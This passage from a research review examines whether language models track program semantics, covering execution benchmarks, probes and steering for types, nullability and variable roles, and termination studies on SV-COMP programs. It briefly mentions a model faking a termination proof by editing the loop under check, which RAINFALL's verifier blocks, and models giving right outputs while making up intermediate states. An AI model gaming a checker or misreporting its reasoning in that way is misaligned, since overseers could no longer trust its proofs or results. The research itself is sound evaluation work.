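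In the most demanding task, a model had to write out the entire run of one of the short programs, including every rule and every intermediate state. Only four models ever succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35%. Even a score this low can reflect high accuracy at each step. The median run has 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step run without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Oddly, Gemini scored higher with the altered rules (35%) than with the ordinary ones (32%).

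### Right outputs with wrong intermediate values

A different kind of evidence comes from asking models about a program's state partway through a run. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, built a benchmark from 60 programming problems, with about four different Python solutions to each, 255 in total. They recorded the programs' variables during execution and used language models to turn the records into 243 questions, such as what value a variable has at the end of a loop's third pass. Human experts then checked the questions.

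For the output score below, a model gets credit for a problem only if it predicts the right output for every test of every solution. The other columns give the average share of intermediate questions it answered correctly, first with a prompt that asked for the answer directly and then with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Outputs, direct | Intermediate values, direct | Intermediate values, step by step |
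|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1% | 61.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen-3 | 5.5% | 9.4% | 18.9% |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in the GPT-5 row "superficial execution" and argue that models reach correct outputs through shortcuts while making up the intermediate states. GPT-5 and o3 fit that description under the direct prompt, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude 3.7 show the reverse. The models that predict outputs best are unlikely to be the worst at following a program. Asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly closes the gap between GPT-5 and the others, which suggests that the direct-prompt results reflect how some models answered more than what they could work out.

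Even with step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models missed about a third of the intermediate questions on average, and Qwen-3 missed about four in five. This is partly because the instructions for writing these questions specified the most error-prone step in each run, whereas the output questions had no such filter. The seven models' scores were also within five points of one another, which could mean that they all fail on the same hard steps, or that some of the questions are ambiguous.

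A wrong intermediate value also doesn't necessarily mean that the model guessed the output. The models answered questions about intermediate values and outputs separately, and sound reasoning about a program can often establish its result without tracing every step, just as it can establish that `f(1000001, False)` halts.

Models also tended to do best on code written by models from their own family, which is harder to dismiss than the benchmark's other result. Equivalent solutions should be equally predictable, apart from differences in length and difficulty, but OpenAI's models scored 98.2% on solutions by OpenAI models, noticeably more than on the rest. This is what one would expect if models still rely partly on surface cues such as a familiar style. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted 88% of outputs correctly under the direct prompt, but got every test of every solution right for only 56% of the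 problems. Some of that gap is expected, because each problem gives the model many chances to fail.

### Do the findings conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and Rinard found that probes read a program's real meaning more easily than an altered one, which they took as evidence that the model represents semantics. Thimmaiah and colleagues saw evidence that models rely on familiar patterns, because the models ran programs far better under the real meaning than under an altered one. Both results could come from a model whose weights encode the ordinary meaning of each instruction. Such a model would follow normal programs but have difficulty following redefined ones. This limitation matters much less for judging software in Python or C, where `+` has its usual meaning, than it would for general-purpose reasoning.

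A model can also give wrong answers about intermediate values even when its hidden states are correct. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic programs, the model often represented the right digit in a usable form but failed to output it, so its output alone would suggest that it never had the digit.

Accuracy fell as runs got longer in all of these experiments. It fell over eight robot instructions in a small model, over three levels of function calls in a 7-billion-parameter model, and over hundreds of lines in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate of decline has varied greatly between models, and the figures for the commercial systems are already old, since the newest models in either behavioural study date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored near-perfectly on short programs with swapped operators, which shows that a weakness of this kind can disappear quickly.

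The probing experiments used small models or tiny programs, and the behavioural experiments did not examine the models' hidden states. Combining the two methods could show how a model reaches a wrong answer, which neither method settles alone. Suppose a researcher redefines `-` as addition in a prompt and asks a model about `f(7, False)`. Under the new rule, `n` is 9 after one pass through the loop and keeps growing, so the call never halts. Under the old rule, `n` is 5 after one pass and the call returns 3. The researcher could train a probe for the value of `n` on ordinary programs and apply it to the model's hidden states when the model wrongly answers 3. If the probe reads 5, the model has executed the program under the old rule. If the probe finds no value that fits either rule, the model may have based its answer on how the code looks.

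## Do models represent types, null values and the roles of variables?

The first probes of code models looked for a program's structure, not the values it computes. According to Vasson and colleagues, Karmakar and Robbes found in 2021 that BERT, a model trained on English prose, could compete with code models on some of these probes, so a good score does not always reflect training on code. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) took on the harder task of recovering whole syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest inside one another. A small part of the hidden states was enough, and the middle layers worked best. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) also looked for dependences, such as which assignment supplies a value and which condition controls a line. The seven models they tested represented syntax well but dependences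 unevenly, and the large models had no great advantage. Anand and colleagues found that the models they studied poorly encoded the links between names and syntax tokens such as `if`.

Since then, researchers have probed three properties that a static analyser can label without running the program: the type of a value, whether the value can be null, and the role of a variable. These labels are easy to produce, so researchers can test models on thousands of programs, many of them real. This makes the evidence better than for termination, side effects or leaks. But as with labels from a taint tracker, a probe learns to predict the analyser's output, which may differ from what happens when the program runs.

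### Types that the code declares

A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number for `n`. Some languages require programmers to declare types, while Python makes declarations optional.

If the code declares a variable's type, a model only has to carry that type from the declaration to the variable. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo looked for the attention heads that do this. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. In each of three general-purpose models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, they found heads that attended most to the word declaring a variable's type when processing the variable's name. The same heads did this in Python, Java and Go, even though the type comes after the name in Python (`n: int`) and before it in Java (`int n`). Probes trained on hidden states from one language identified types in the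 other two with 72 to 100% accuracy.

North and colleagues then switched these heads off. Probes trained and tested on Python fell from 100% accuracy to between 30 and 55%, depending on the model, but those trained and tested on Java stayed at 85 to 98%, possibly because they relied on syntax instead. The experiment measured the effect with existing probes, so it does not show how the models' own answers would change. A newly trained probe might also have found some of the missing information elsewhere, as with Jiang's deleted parity direction.

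### Types that the model must infer

Carrying a declared type is closer to copying than to inference. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, tested inference with programs like this one, where `?` marks a gap in a function's name:

```python
def f_a(p):
    return p * 2.5

def f_b(q):
    return q.upper()

w = "river"
r = f_?(w)
```

Only `f_b` fits, because Python cannot multiply text by 2.5. To see this, a model has to infer what each function accepts and compare it with the type of `w`. Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 examples in each of three versions: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. They used eight types, consisting of four basic types and lists of each, and gave every version its own random names and constants.

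They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the gap in CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and SantaCoder (1.1 billion). The table gives the probes' selectivity, which is their accuracy minus that of a probe trained on random labels. Since the random-label probes did about as well as guessing, a perfect probe would score about 87.5 when choosing among eight types and 50 when choosing between two functions.

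| What the probe predicts | CodeLlama, annotated Python | CodeLlama, unannotated | SantaCoder, annotated Python | SantaCoder, unannotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the argument (`w`) | 86 | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Type of the result (`r`) | 83 | 44 | 79 | 40 |
| Which function fits | 47 | 12 | 43 | 4 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because the text often reveals the type. In the example, the quotation marks around `river` are enough to identify its type. The second row is a better test of inference, and its scores halve without annotations. Even those scores may overstate how much the models inferred. A probe that could read only the two functions' return types and guessed between them would be right at least half the time. That corresponds to a selectivity of 37.5, or somewhat more if the two functions sometimes return the same type. The probes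 scored 44 and 40, so there is little evidence that either model had combined the facts needed to choose the right type.

The low selectivity for result types in unannotated Python seems to come from the hidden states rather than the probe. Gorgone and Carcassi trained a CodeLlama probe on unannotated Python, and its selectivity for the result type rose from 44 to 74 when they tested it on annotated Python. The probe could evidently detect result types when the model had represented them. Probes trained on unannotated Python also worked on Java, with selectivities of 47 and 73 for the argument type. Some of that transfer may come from shared notation, since both languages put text in quotation marks, but they write lists quite differently.

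Probe selectivity for the argument type fell when Gorgone and Carcassi renamed each variable after a wrong type (`w` might become `var_int`, for example). In unannotated Python, it fell from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. It also fell by about 20 points in annotated Python, even though the correct type was in the text. They note that their probes cannot show whether either model uses type information when it writes code.

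### Repairing wrong predictions

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tested directly whether models use internal representations of types. They removed one type annotation from each of a set of real Python and TypeScript files and kept the cases where a model predicted it correctly. They then edited each file by renaming variables, renaming types and deleting other annotations, which left the correct answer unchanged, until the model got it wrong. In one 70-line file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make a model predict `Repository`, a type it had made up, instead of `dict`.

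To build a steering vector, the researchers took the model's hidden state just before the missing type in each original file, subtracted its hidden state at the same point in the edited file, and averaged the differences over hundreds of files. They added this vector to five neighbouring layers while the model processed other edited files, for which it had previously predicted the wrong type. In TypeScript files with every kind of edit, steering in the middle layers corrected 50 to 60% of the predictions, depending on the model. When the only edits were renamed types, it corrected up to 80%.

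A 2024 version of the paper has exact figures for two StarCoderBase models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Lucchetti and Guha compared the share of wrong Python answers that the steering vector corrected with the share that a random vector corrected:

| Edits to the file | 1B, steering | 1B, random | 7B, steering | 7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| Delete other annotations | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
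| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

Here the model itself writes the right type, whereas a probe can find the right type in a hidden state that the model never uses. The vector cannot have supplied the answer, because Lucchetti and Guha added the same vector to every file, whether the right type was `str`, `dict` or a class specific to one project. In the 2025 tests, no type was the answer to more than 4 of the 100 questions in a set, so a vector that only pushed the model towards `str` would have corrected at most 4%. The information about the right type must have come from the model's own processing of each file, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the information needed for the right one.

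The source of that information is less clear. Lucchetti and Guha acknowledge that most of the models were trained on the original files. A model may have memorized a variable's type, such as `dict`, instead of inferring it from how the code uses the variable. An edited file still resembles the original, so steering might help the model retrieve the memorized type. Repeating the experiment on files written after the models were trained would distinguish memorization from inference.

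Part of the vector may also reflect how normal the code looks rather than type prediction, because the vector is the average difference between ordinary code and code with names like `__tmp0`. Comparing edited files that the model gets wrong with edited files it still gets right would remove this difference.

The results for renamed variables matter most here because they bear on whether a model infers a type from a variable's use or from its name. They are also the weakest, at 24% in the smaller model, compared with 17% for random vectors. Random vectors probably have some success because Lucchetti and Guha stopped editing the code as soon as a model made a mistake, which leaves many near misses that a small disturbance can reverse.

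Two other findings support their view that steering switches on a general ability to predict types. For most edits, vectors built from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python as vectors built from Python. With renamed types, for example, the TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the smaller StarCoderBase model's answers, compared with 90% for the Python vector. Steering also nearly always worked better than putting two solved examples of edited files in the prompt.

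Steering did little to make vague answers more precise. Predicting `any`, a type that permits every value, is rarely wrong but gives no information, and `dict` may be acceptable where the file uses `Config`. Across every combination of model, language and edit that Lucchetti and Guha compared, steering changed fewer of a model's "wrong" answers to the expected answer when more of them still passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69).

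### Values that may be missing

A value is nullable if it may be absent. Python represents an absent value as `None`, and C uses a null pointer. Forgetting that a value may be absent is a common source of bugs. For example, `f` fails at the first subtraction if a caller passes `None` as `n`.

In March 2025, Sanchez-Stern and Tondwalkar of the research group dmodel published a study of nullability in Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, with copies saved throughout training. They wrote 15 short programs that a model could complete correctly only by accounting for missing values. They also trained probes on hidden states, with labels from mypy, a static type checker for Python. Mypy is conservative, so it would treat a variable as nullable even if the program set it to `None` only when `n * (n + 1)` was odd, which never happens.

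They used mass-mean probes, which are even simpler than ordinary linear ones. The probe's direction is the difference between two averages:

w = (mean hidden state for nullable variables) − (mean hidden state for other variables)

The score for a new variable is w · h. The method only computes averages and does not search for the weights that best separate the examples, so the probe has little opportunity to learn the task by itself.

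Both kinds of evidence grew stronger with model size and training. Larger models, and copies saved later in training, represented nullability more clearly. In the completion tests, models first learned to handle missing values within a single function, where they satisfied many of the type checker's rules. They learned to track missing values from one part of a program to another only later.

Some of this ability may depend on familiar text. Consider a loop over a list:

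```python
for r in [4, None, 9]:
    total = total + r
```

A reader has to see that one item of the list is `None`, conclude that any item might be, and apply that to `r`. A model trained on many similar loops could skip this reasoning and add a check for `None` because such loops usually have one. Testing it on loops with random names and constants would help to show whether it does. The probe was mainly used to build a display that marks each variable in a program as nullable or not, based on the model's hidden states. Nullability can therefore be decoded from these models, but it is still unclear whether they use the probe's direction when they write a check.

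### What a variable is for

Experienced programmers recognise variables by the jobs they do. The computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi identified eleven such roles while studying how people learn to program. The variables `n` and `steps` in `f` are "steppers", which move through a predictable sequence. `secret` is a "fixed value" and `log` is a "container". If the line `steps = steps + 1` became `steps = steps + prices[n]`, `steps` would be a "gatherer", which accumulates data. Other roles include the "most-wanted holder", which keeps the best value found so far, and the "one-way flag", which changes at most once.

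Roles are not strictly semantic properties, because two programs can behave identically but use variables in different roles. To find the largest number in a list, one program might use a most-wanted holder, while another sorts the list and takes the last item. But a variable's role does depend on how its value changes during a run, and its name alone is not enough to determine the role.

Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that detect all eleven roles from a program's syntax, control flow and data dependences. They applied the rules to 126,926 real files in five languages and labelled about 1.7 million variables. When a person checked 660 variables, 86% of the roles assigned by the rules were right, but the rules missed 32% of the roles that the person found. Some variables treated as lacking a role therefore do have it, which limits how well any probe can score.

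The probes covered five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For each variable with a given role, Vasson and colleagues found another without it, in the same language and in similar-looking code. On 4,238 such pairs, the probes' average AUROC was about 0.91 for every model. They compared the probes with two classifiers that saw only fragments of text, one from the variable's name and the other from the code up to the point where the probe took its reading. Two further tests replaced the variable's name with a neutral one and edited the program to remove the role:

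| Test | Probes | Classifier using code | Classifier using names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with neutral names | 0.88 to 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Original ranked above its edited version | 81 to 88% | 75% | 50% |

Neutral names lowered the probes' AUROC by less than two points, so the probes depended little on the variable's own name. On the edits, which are a harder test, the probes' lead over the code classifier shrinks to between 6 and 13 points. A language model checked that each edit removed the role, but nobody ran the programs to confirm it.

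The results depend heavily on where in the code the probe reads the hidden state. In `steps = steps + 1`, the first `steps` comes before the expression that determines its role, so the hidden state there cannot reflect that role. In one layer of each model, probes ranked the original above the edit in 50 to 59% of pairs at that position, compared with 79 to 92% at the end of the statement. The main results come from a third position, an extra mention of the variable that Vasson and colleagues inserted after the statement, as if a programmer had added `print(steps)`.

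Accuracy also varied between languages. For steppers, the AUROC was 0.97 in Python but 0.68 in JavaScript, although the same probes covered both.

### Ranking against thresholds

The probes ranked most original variables above their edited versions, but they still assigned the old role to 68 to 71% of the edited variables, depending on the model. They assigned that role to roughly 95% of the originals, so a positive result was weak evidence that a variable still had it.

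Both results can be true if a probe's score is the sum of two parts, r and c. The part r comes from the role, and c comes from everything else that tends to accompany it, such as a loop, a nearby comparison or a typical arrangement of lines. An original program then scores c + r, and an edited version without the role scores c. Because the two programs share the same surroundings, the original ranks higher whenever r is positive, however large c is. But the probe still classifies the edited version as having the role if c alone exceeds the cut-off.

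With a cut-off of 0.5, three pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Original | Edited version | Ranked correctly? | Edited version rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The probe ranks every pair correctly but wrongly accepts two of the three edited versions. Vasson and colleagues chose their cut-offs using ordinary negative examples, which were different variables, usually in other programs. Those tend to have lower values of c, so a fairly low cut-off rejects them. A higher cut-off would reject more of the edited versions but also miss more of the originals. Training the probe with edited programs among the negatives might work better, since it would penalise reliance on the surroundings.

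A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.91 and still be unreliable on the programs that matter most, those that look right but behave differently. Its ranking is still useful for checking whether a change removed a role when both versions of the program are available, but it is much less useful for judging a new program with nothing to compare it to.

### Does the model use roles when it writes?

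Vasson and colleagues looked for the single sparse autoencoder feature that best identified each role. These features did worse than the probes, with average AUROCs of only 0.72 to 0.78. The one chosen for one-way flags in a layer of Gemma 3 4B scored 0.95 on matched pairs but 0.35 on role-changing edits, which is worse than guessing. Its existing label is "boolean data types", and it apparently detected true-or-false values in general, which can remain after an edit that lets a flag change back and forth. Combining 64 features recovered most of the lost performance on matched pairs, so information about roles seems to be spread over many features.

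Asking the models directly also worked less well than probing. Given eight examples, Gemma 3 12B answered about 66% of yes-or-no questions about roles correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the five models, the probes averaged 83% on a similar set of variables. The comparison is rough, partly because the questions were put to versions of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

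To test use, Vasson and colleagues steered three Gemma models as they solved short Python problems. They added feature directions to introduce a role, or removed them to suppress one. Removal often changed the code:

| Model | Cases where the role disappeared | Cases where it disappeared and the program passed its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 of 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 of 109 |
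| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 of 187 |

Counting only programs that passed, removal beat random features by 1 to 4 percentage points and addition beat them by 1 to 2, but none of these differences was statistically clear. In another experiment, Vasson and colleagues used a calibration step to set the steering strength, requiring that the programs stay as correct as before. This step set the strength to zero in ten of eleven combinations of model and role.

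This is weak evidence that the models ignore roles. If a model needs the idea of a "best value so far" to write a search, removing that idea should break the search, so a successful removal should cause some failed tests. Even without steering, the models solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 problems, which left few correct programs in which a role could change without causing a failure. But removing random features sometimes did similar damage. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for most-wanted holders eliminated the role every time, and so did removing at least one random feature.

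The experiments on types set an easier task because the model only had to write one type name, and the one correct answer was known in advance. A similar test for roles could ask a model whether the final value of `steps` depends on `prices`, once for the version of `f` that adds 1 and once for the version that adds `prices[n]`. Swapping only the part of the hidden state that a role probe reads between the two versions would show whether the answer changes with the role, without requiring the model to write a whole working program while being steered.

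## Do models track whether a program terminates?

Researchers have studied types and variable roles both by testing models' outputs and by probing their hidden states. In large-scale tests, the best models now judge termination about as well as specialised tools. But nobody seems to have published a probe that reads termination from a language model's hidden states, so the evidence about how models represent it is only indirect.

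### The verification contest

In the largest test, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan and colleagues gave five models the termination tasks from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual contest for software-verification tools. The tasks are 2,328 C programs, and 65.6% of them terminate on every input. The programs range from artificial puzzles to real software. They average about 6,000 tokens, and the longest is close to 97,000.

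A model can answer that a program terminates, that it does not, or that it doesn't know. If it answers that the program does not terminate, it must also supply a witness. The contest's scoring is lopsided:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct, with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
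| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

With these penalties, guessing loses points on average. If a program terminates with probability p, the expected score for answering "terminates" is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 94%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same if the witness is certain to be valid, and higher if it might be invalid.

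Sultan and colleagues therefore also tried a cautious way of using each model. They collected 20 answers per program, drew ten at random, and accepted a verdict only if all ten agreed, ignoring any "unknown" among them. If the answers conflicted, they recorded "unknown". The table gives average scores over 100 repetitions:

| Model | One answer | Ten answers in agreement | Programs left "unknown" by the vote |
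|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

PROTON won the contest with 3,685 points out of a possible 4,079, ahead of UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219, so with voting GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third. The comparison is loose, because the tools had 15 minutes on four processor cores per program, while the models ran on much more expensive hardware and answered many times.

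Some of the differences in score reflect caution more than ability, which F1 measures better here. For non-terminating programs, F1 is high only if a model finds most of them and raises few false alarms. With single answers, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.98 on terminating programs and 0.97 on non-terminating ones, and Claude had 0.98 and 0.96. CWM (0.91 and 0.80) and Qwen (0.90 and 0.78) had almost the same F1 scores, but CWM scored over 1,200 points more, partly because it answered "unknown" three times as often.

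Every model's score fell as programs got longer. The programs GPT-5 correctly judged to terminate averaged 4,422 tokens, compared with 13,492 for those it wrongly judged to terminate. Length may not be the cause, since longer programs also tend to be more complicated. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on tasks about ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, but failed on 15% of one large group of multi-threaded programs, in which several parts run at once.

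SV-COMP publishes its programs with the correct answers, so the models may have seen both in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, partly because accuracy fell as programs got longer. That is weak evidence, since longer programs are also harder to memorise. Testing the models on programs rewritten to look different but behave the same would be better, but Sultan and colleagues left doing this systematically to future work.

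### Right verdicts without valid proofs

The contest's witness for non-termination, a graph with a cycle, is called a witness automaton. Its nodes are points in the program, and each edge is a line of code, sometimes with a condition that has to hold there. For `f`, a witness could have these edges:

| From | To | Line of code | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Loop test | `steps = 0` | `n` is even |
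| Loop test | A | `while n != 1` (true) | `n` is even |
| A | B | `n = n - 2` | |
| B | Loop test | `steps = steps + 1` | |

The last three edges form the cycle. A separate program, the validator, checks that `f` can follow them forever, which it can because the loop keeps an even `n` even. One endless run is enough to refute termination, so the witness doesn't have to name a starting value such as 4 or cover the odd numbers below 1.

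Models are much worse at producing these graphs than at giving verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program does not terminate, its witness graph was valid only 41.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for Claude and between 25% and 31% for the other three models. Few of the failures were due to formatting. GPT-5's graphs were all well formed, but the validator rejected most of them because of their content. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since Sultan and colleagues used one validator, while the contest accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it.

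This weakness barely affects the scores, because the contest doesn't require proof that a program terminates. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), this was still true in 2026, when tools could submit such proofs only in a trial mode that did not count. PROTON won the termination category again that year with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, and UAutomizer came second with 2,616 (SV-COMP, 2026). Under the same rules, a tool that judged every program correctly but never produced a valid witness would have scored about 3,177 and taken second place.

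An invalid graph does not prove that a model was guessing, because the format is fiddly. Sultan and colleagues therefore tried a simpler one, the divergence precondition, which is a logical formula for the inputs on which a program runs forever. For `f`, it is

n is even or n < 1

The formula must cover every input on which `f` loops and no others. "n is even" is sound, because `f` loops on every even n, but incomplete, because `f` also loops on −1. "n ≠ 1" is complete but unsound, because it includes 7, on which `f` terminates. An automatic theorem prover checked whether each model's formula was logically equivalent to one written by a person.

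On 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two inputs, Claude gave an exact formula 87% of the time and a valid graph 80% of the time. CWM and Qwen did only slightly worse on both. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involved products or squares, Claude's formulas were exact 77% of the time. Many of its errors resembled answering "n is even" for `f`.

Claude's 80% on these short programs is about twice its rate on the whole contest, so the format alone can't explain most of the invalid graphs. The formulas are also the strongest behavioural evidence that models follow what the programs do. A model can guess a yes-or-no verdict from a program's appearance, but it is unlikely to guess the exact set of inputs on which the program loops. It also couldn't have memorised the formulas from the contest's files, because Sultan and colleagues wrote them for this experiment.

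### How much depends on written reasoning

Claude and CWM wrote about 1,400 tokens per program on average before finishing their answers. *CWM* measures how much such reasoning matters with its own benchmark, HaltEval-prelim, which contains 230 Python programs, half of them non-terminating. Llama-3-70B translated the programs from C, and the researchers checked by hand that each translation kept the original's behaviour. For a non-terminating program, a model also had to name an input that makes the program loop forever. The researchers checked the input by seeing whether the program was still running after five seconds.

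| Model | Immediate answer | Prompted to reason step by step | Full reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 37% | 55% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 68% | 94% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 48% | Not tested |

A model that always answered "terminates" would score 50%. The immediate answers score lower, partly because a correct "does not terminate" got no credit unless it came with a suitable input.

Although CWM's training included millions of recorded program runs, it had no advantage over Qwen. This makes some sense, because a finite recording can't show that a run never ends. In one example, CWM reasoned through several specific inputs and then generalised to all of them, which is a different skill from predicting the next state.

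The team had expected the task to be hard because termination is undecidable. It warns against reading too much into the 94%, since the programs are small and real software typically has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each one that does not terminate. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1 and a model judges 94% of each kind correctly, it will raise more than 60 false alarms for every endless loop it finds. Valid witnesses would let a reviewer discard the false alarms automatically, so the models' difficulty in producing such witnesses is a practical problem.

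### A bias towards "it terminates"

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, tested 14 models on 500 tasks from SV-COMP 2025, covering termination and four other properties. They removed comments, which might reveal the answer, and balanced the tasks so that each property held in half of them. These are some of the results for termination, from 50 programs of each kind:

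| Model | Terminating programs judged correctly | Non-terminating programs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.5% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 99% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.5% | 100% |

Most models were biased towards answering that a program terminates. The bias was strong in several small models and in Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. On programs of more than 100 lines, Mistral found only 5% of the non-terminating ones. The two GPT-OSS models made the opposite error and too often answered that a program doesn't terminate. For the other properties, Bayer and colleagues found a similar bias towards answering that a program has no problem, and it was often stronger.

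One of the programs is close to the running example:

```c
unsigned int x = __VERIFIER_nondet_uint();
if (x > 0) {
    while (x != 0) {
        x = x - 2;
    }
}
```

The first line sets `x` to an arbitrary whole number. An `unsigned int` cannot be negative, so 1 − 2 wraps round to 4,294,967,295, which is also odd. If `x` starts odd, repeatedly subtracting 2 keeps it odd, so it never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3's answer mentioned the wrap-around but still included the false conclusion that repeated subtraction must eventually reach 0.

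Bayer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the models' mistakes. In 66 of 136 cases where a model missed non-termination, it had confused "can terminate" with "must terminate". For `f`, this would mean concluding that `f` terminates because `f(7, False)` halts. These models may have followed individual runs correctly but then judged whether some run halts instead of whether every run does.

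To reduce the bias, Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the output of Soteria, a symbolic execution engine, which runs a program with symbols in place of specific inputs and records the conditions that lead to each path. They ran Soteria on open-source C code and kept 3,208 traces in which it proved that a fault occurs on every possible input. Training took about ten minutes on eight GPUs. The traces concerned faults such as memory errors, and Soteria does not check termination.

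| Qwen3-8B | Terminating programs judged correctly | Non-terminating programs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reasoning mode off | 96% | 78.5% |
| Original, reasoning mode on | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Trained on traces, reasoning mode off | 93.5% | 79.5% |
| Trained on traces, reasoning mode on | 83% | 94.5% |

With reasoning on, the trained model found more of the endless loops but misjudged more of the programs that halt, so its average over the two kinds rose only from 88.5% to 88.8%. It may have become more likely to report a fault without getting better at recognising one, which would not be surprising after training only on faulty programs.

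Some evidence counts against that reading. The trained model ran out of space before answering 13.4% of all tasks, and Bayer and colleagues counted those as wrong. Among the answers it finished across all five properties, it found 77% of violations, up from 51% for the original model with reasoning off. When the property held, it was almost as accurate as before. The researchers also trained a copy on only the C files behind the traces, and its accuracy on endless loops fell to 59%. Training on the traces evidently gave the model something that training on the code did not, but it is uncertain whether that includes anything about termination.

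### Leaving the proof to a checker

The gap between verdict and proof shrinks when a model can try again after a failed proof. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, built a system called RAINFALL in which a language model proposes a ranking function, the decreasing quantity that proves a loop ends. The model writes it as extra code and assertions in four marked places around the loop. A verifier then makes three checks:

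1. The model has not changed what the original program does.
2. The assertions cover everything a termination proof needs.
3. The assertions hold on every run.

If a check fails, RAINFALL gives the model the reason and prompts it to try again. Without the first check, a model could appear to prove termination by editing the loop.

RAINFALL, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating C programs. PROTON 2.1, the version that won the 2026 contest, proved it for 311. PROTON now includes a language model too, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama that its developers trained to suggest ranking functions. RAINFALL combined with the non-neural part of PROTON proved termination for 346.

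Medley and Manolios report a similar benefit in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*. They combined two language models with a theorem prover's built-in automation and solved 39% more problems than the better model did alone.

Because the verifier filters out bad suggestions, these proofs don't show whether the model represents termination. All of RAINFALL's programs also terminate, so the experiment doesn't test the ability to find endless loops.

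### What the answers reveal about hidden states

A model may correctly work out whether `f` terminates entirely through its written steps, without representing the answer beforehand. Once it has written "so the loop never ends", a probe could recover the answer from its hidden states, but this would only show that those states encode what the model has already written.

The most relevant figures are therefore the immediate answers on HaltEval-prelim, which were poor. But the models had to both recognise an endless loop and name an input that triggers it, and a model might manage the first without the second. Even the results that Bayer and colleagues describe as having no chain of thought are not immediate answers, because they prompted the models to go through the code step by step. A simple improvement would be to ask only whether a program halts on a stated input, and to record the probabilities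 of "yes" and "no" before the model writes anything.

By the five-part standard, the behavioural studies have good labels, which come from verification tools and human checks. Sultan and colleagues report that replacing the names in HaltEval-prelim programs did not lower accuracy, which partly meets the requirement of stability under renaming. But none of the studies compared the models with a classifier that uses only surface cues, or tested pairs of programs that differ by one small edit. None examined hidden states either, so they do not address the part about interventions.

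The closest probing study is *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, whose Karel programs had no loops and always halted. It is still a useful precedent because it probed facts that describe only part of the program's state, such as the direction the robot faced. Following such facts from step to step is a form of abstract interpretation, the method behind the parity analysis of `f`.

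### The missing experiment

A direct test could start from the `!=` and `>` versions of `f`, together with a third version that subtracts 1 instead of 2:

| Loop | `n` = 7 | `n` = 4 | `n` = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while n != 1`, subtract 2 | Halts | Loops | Loops |
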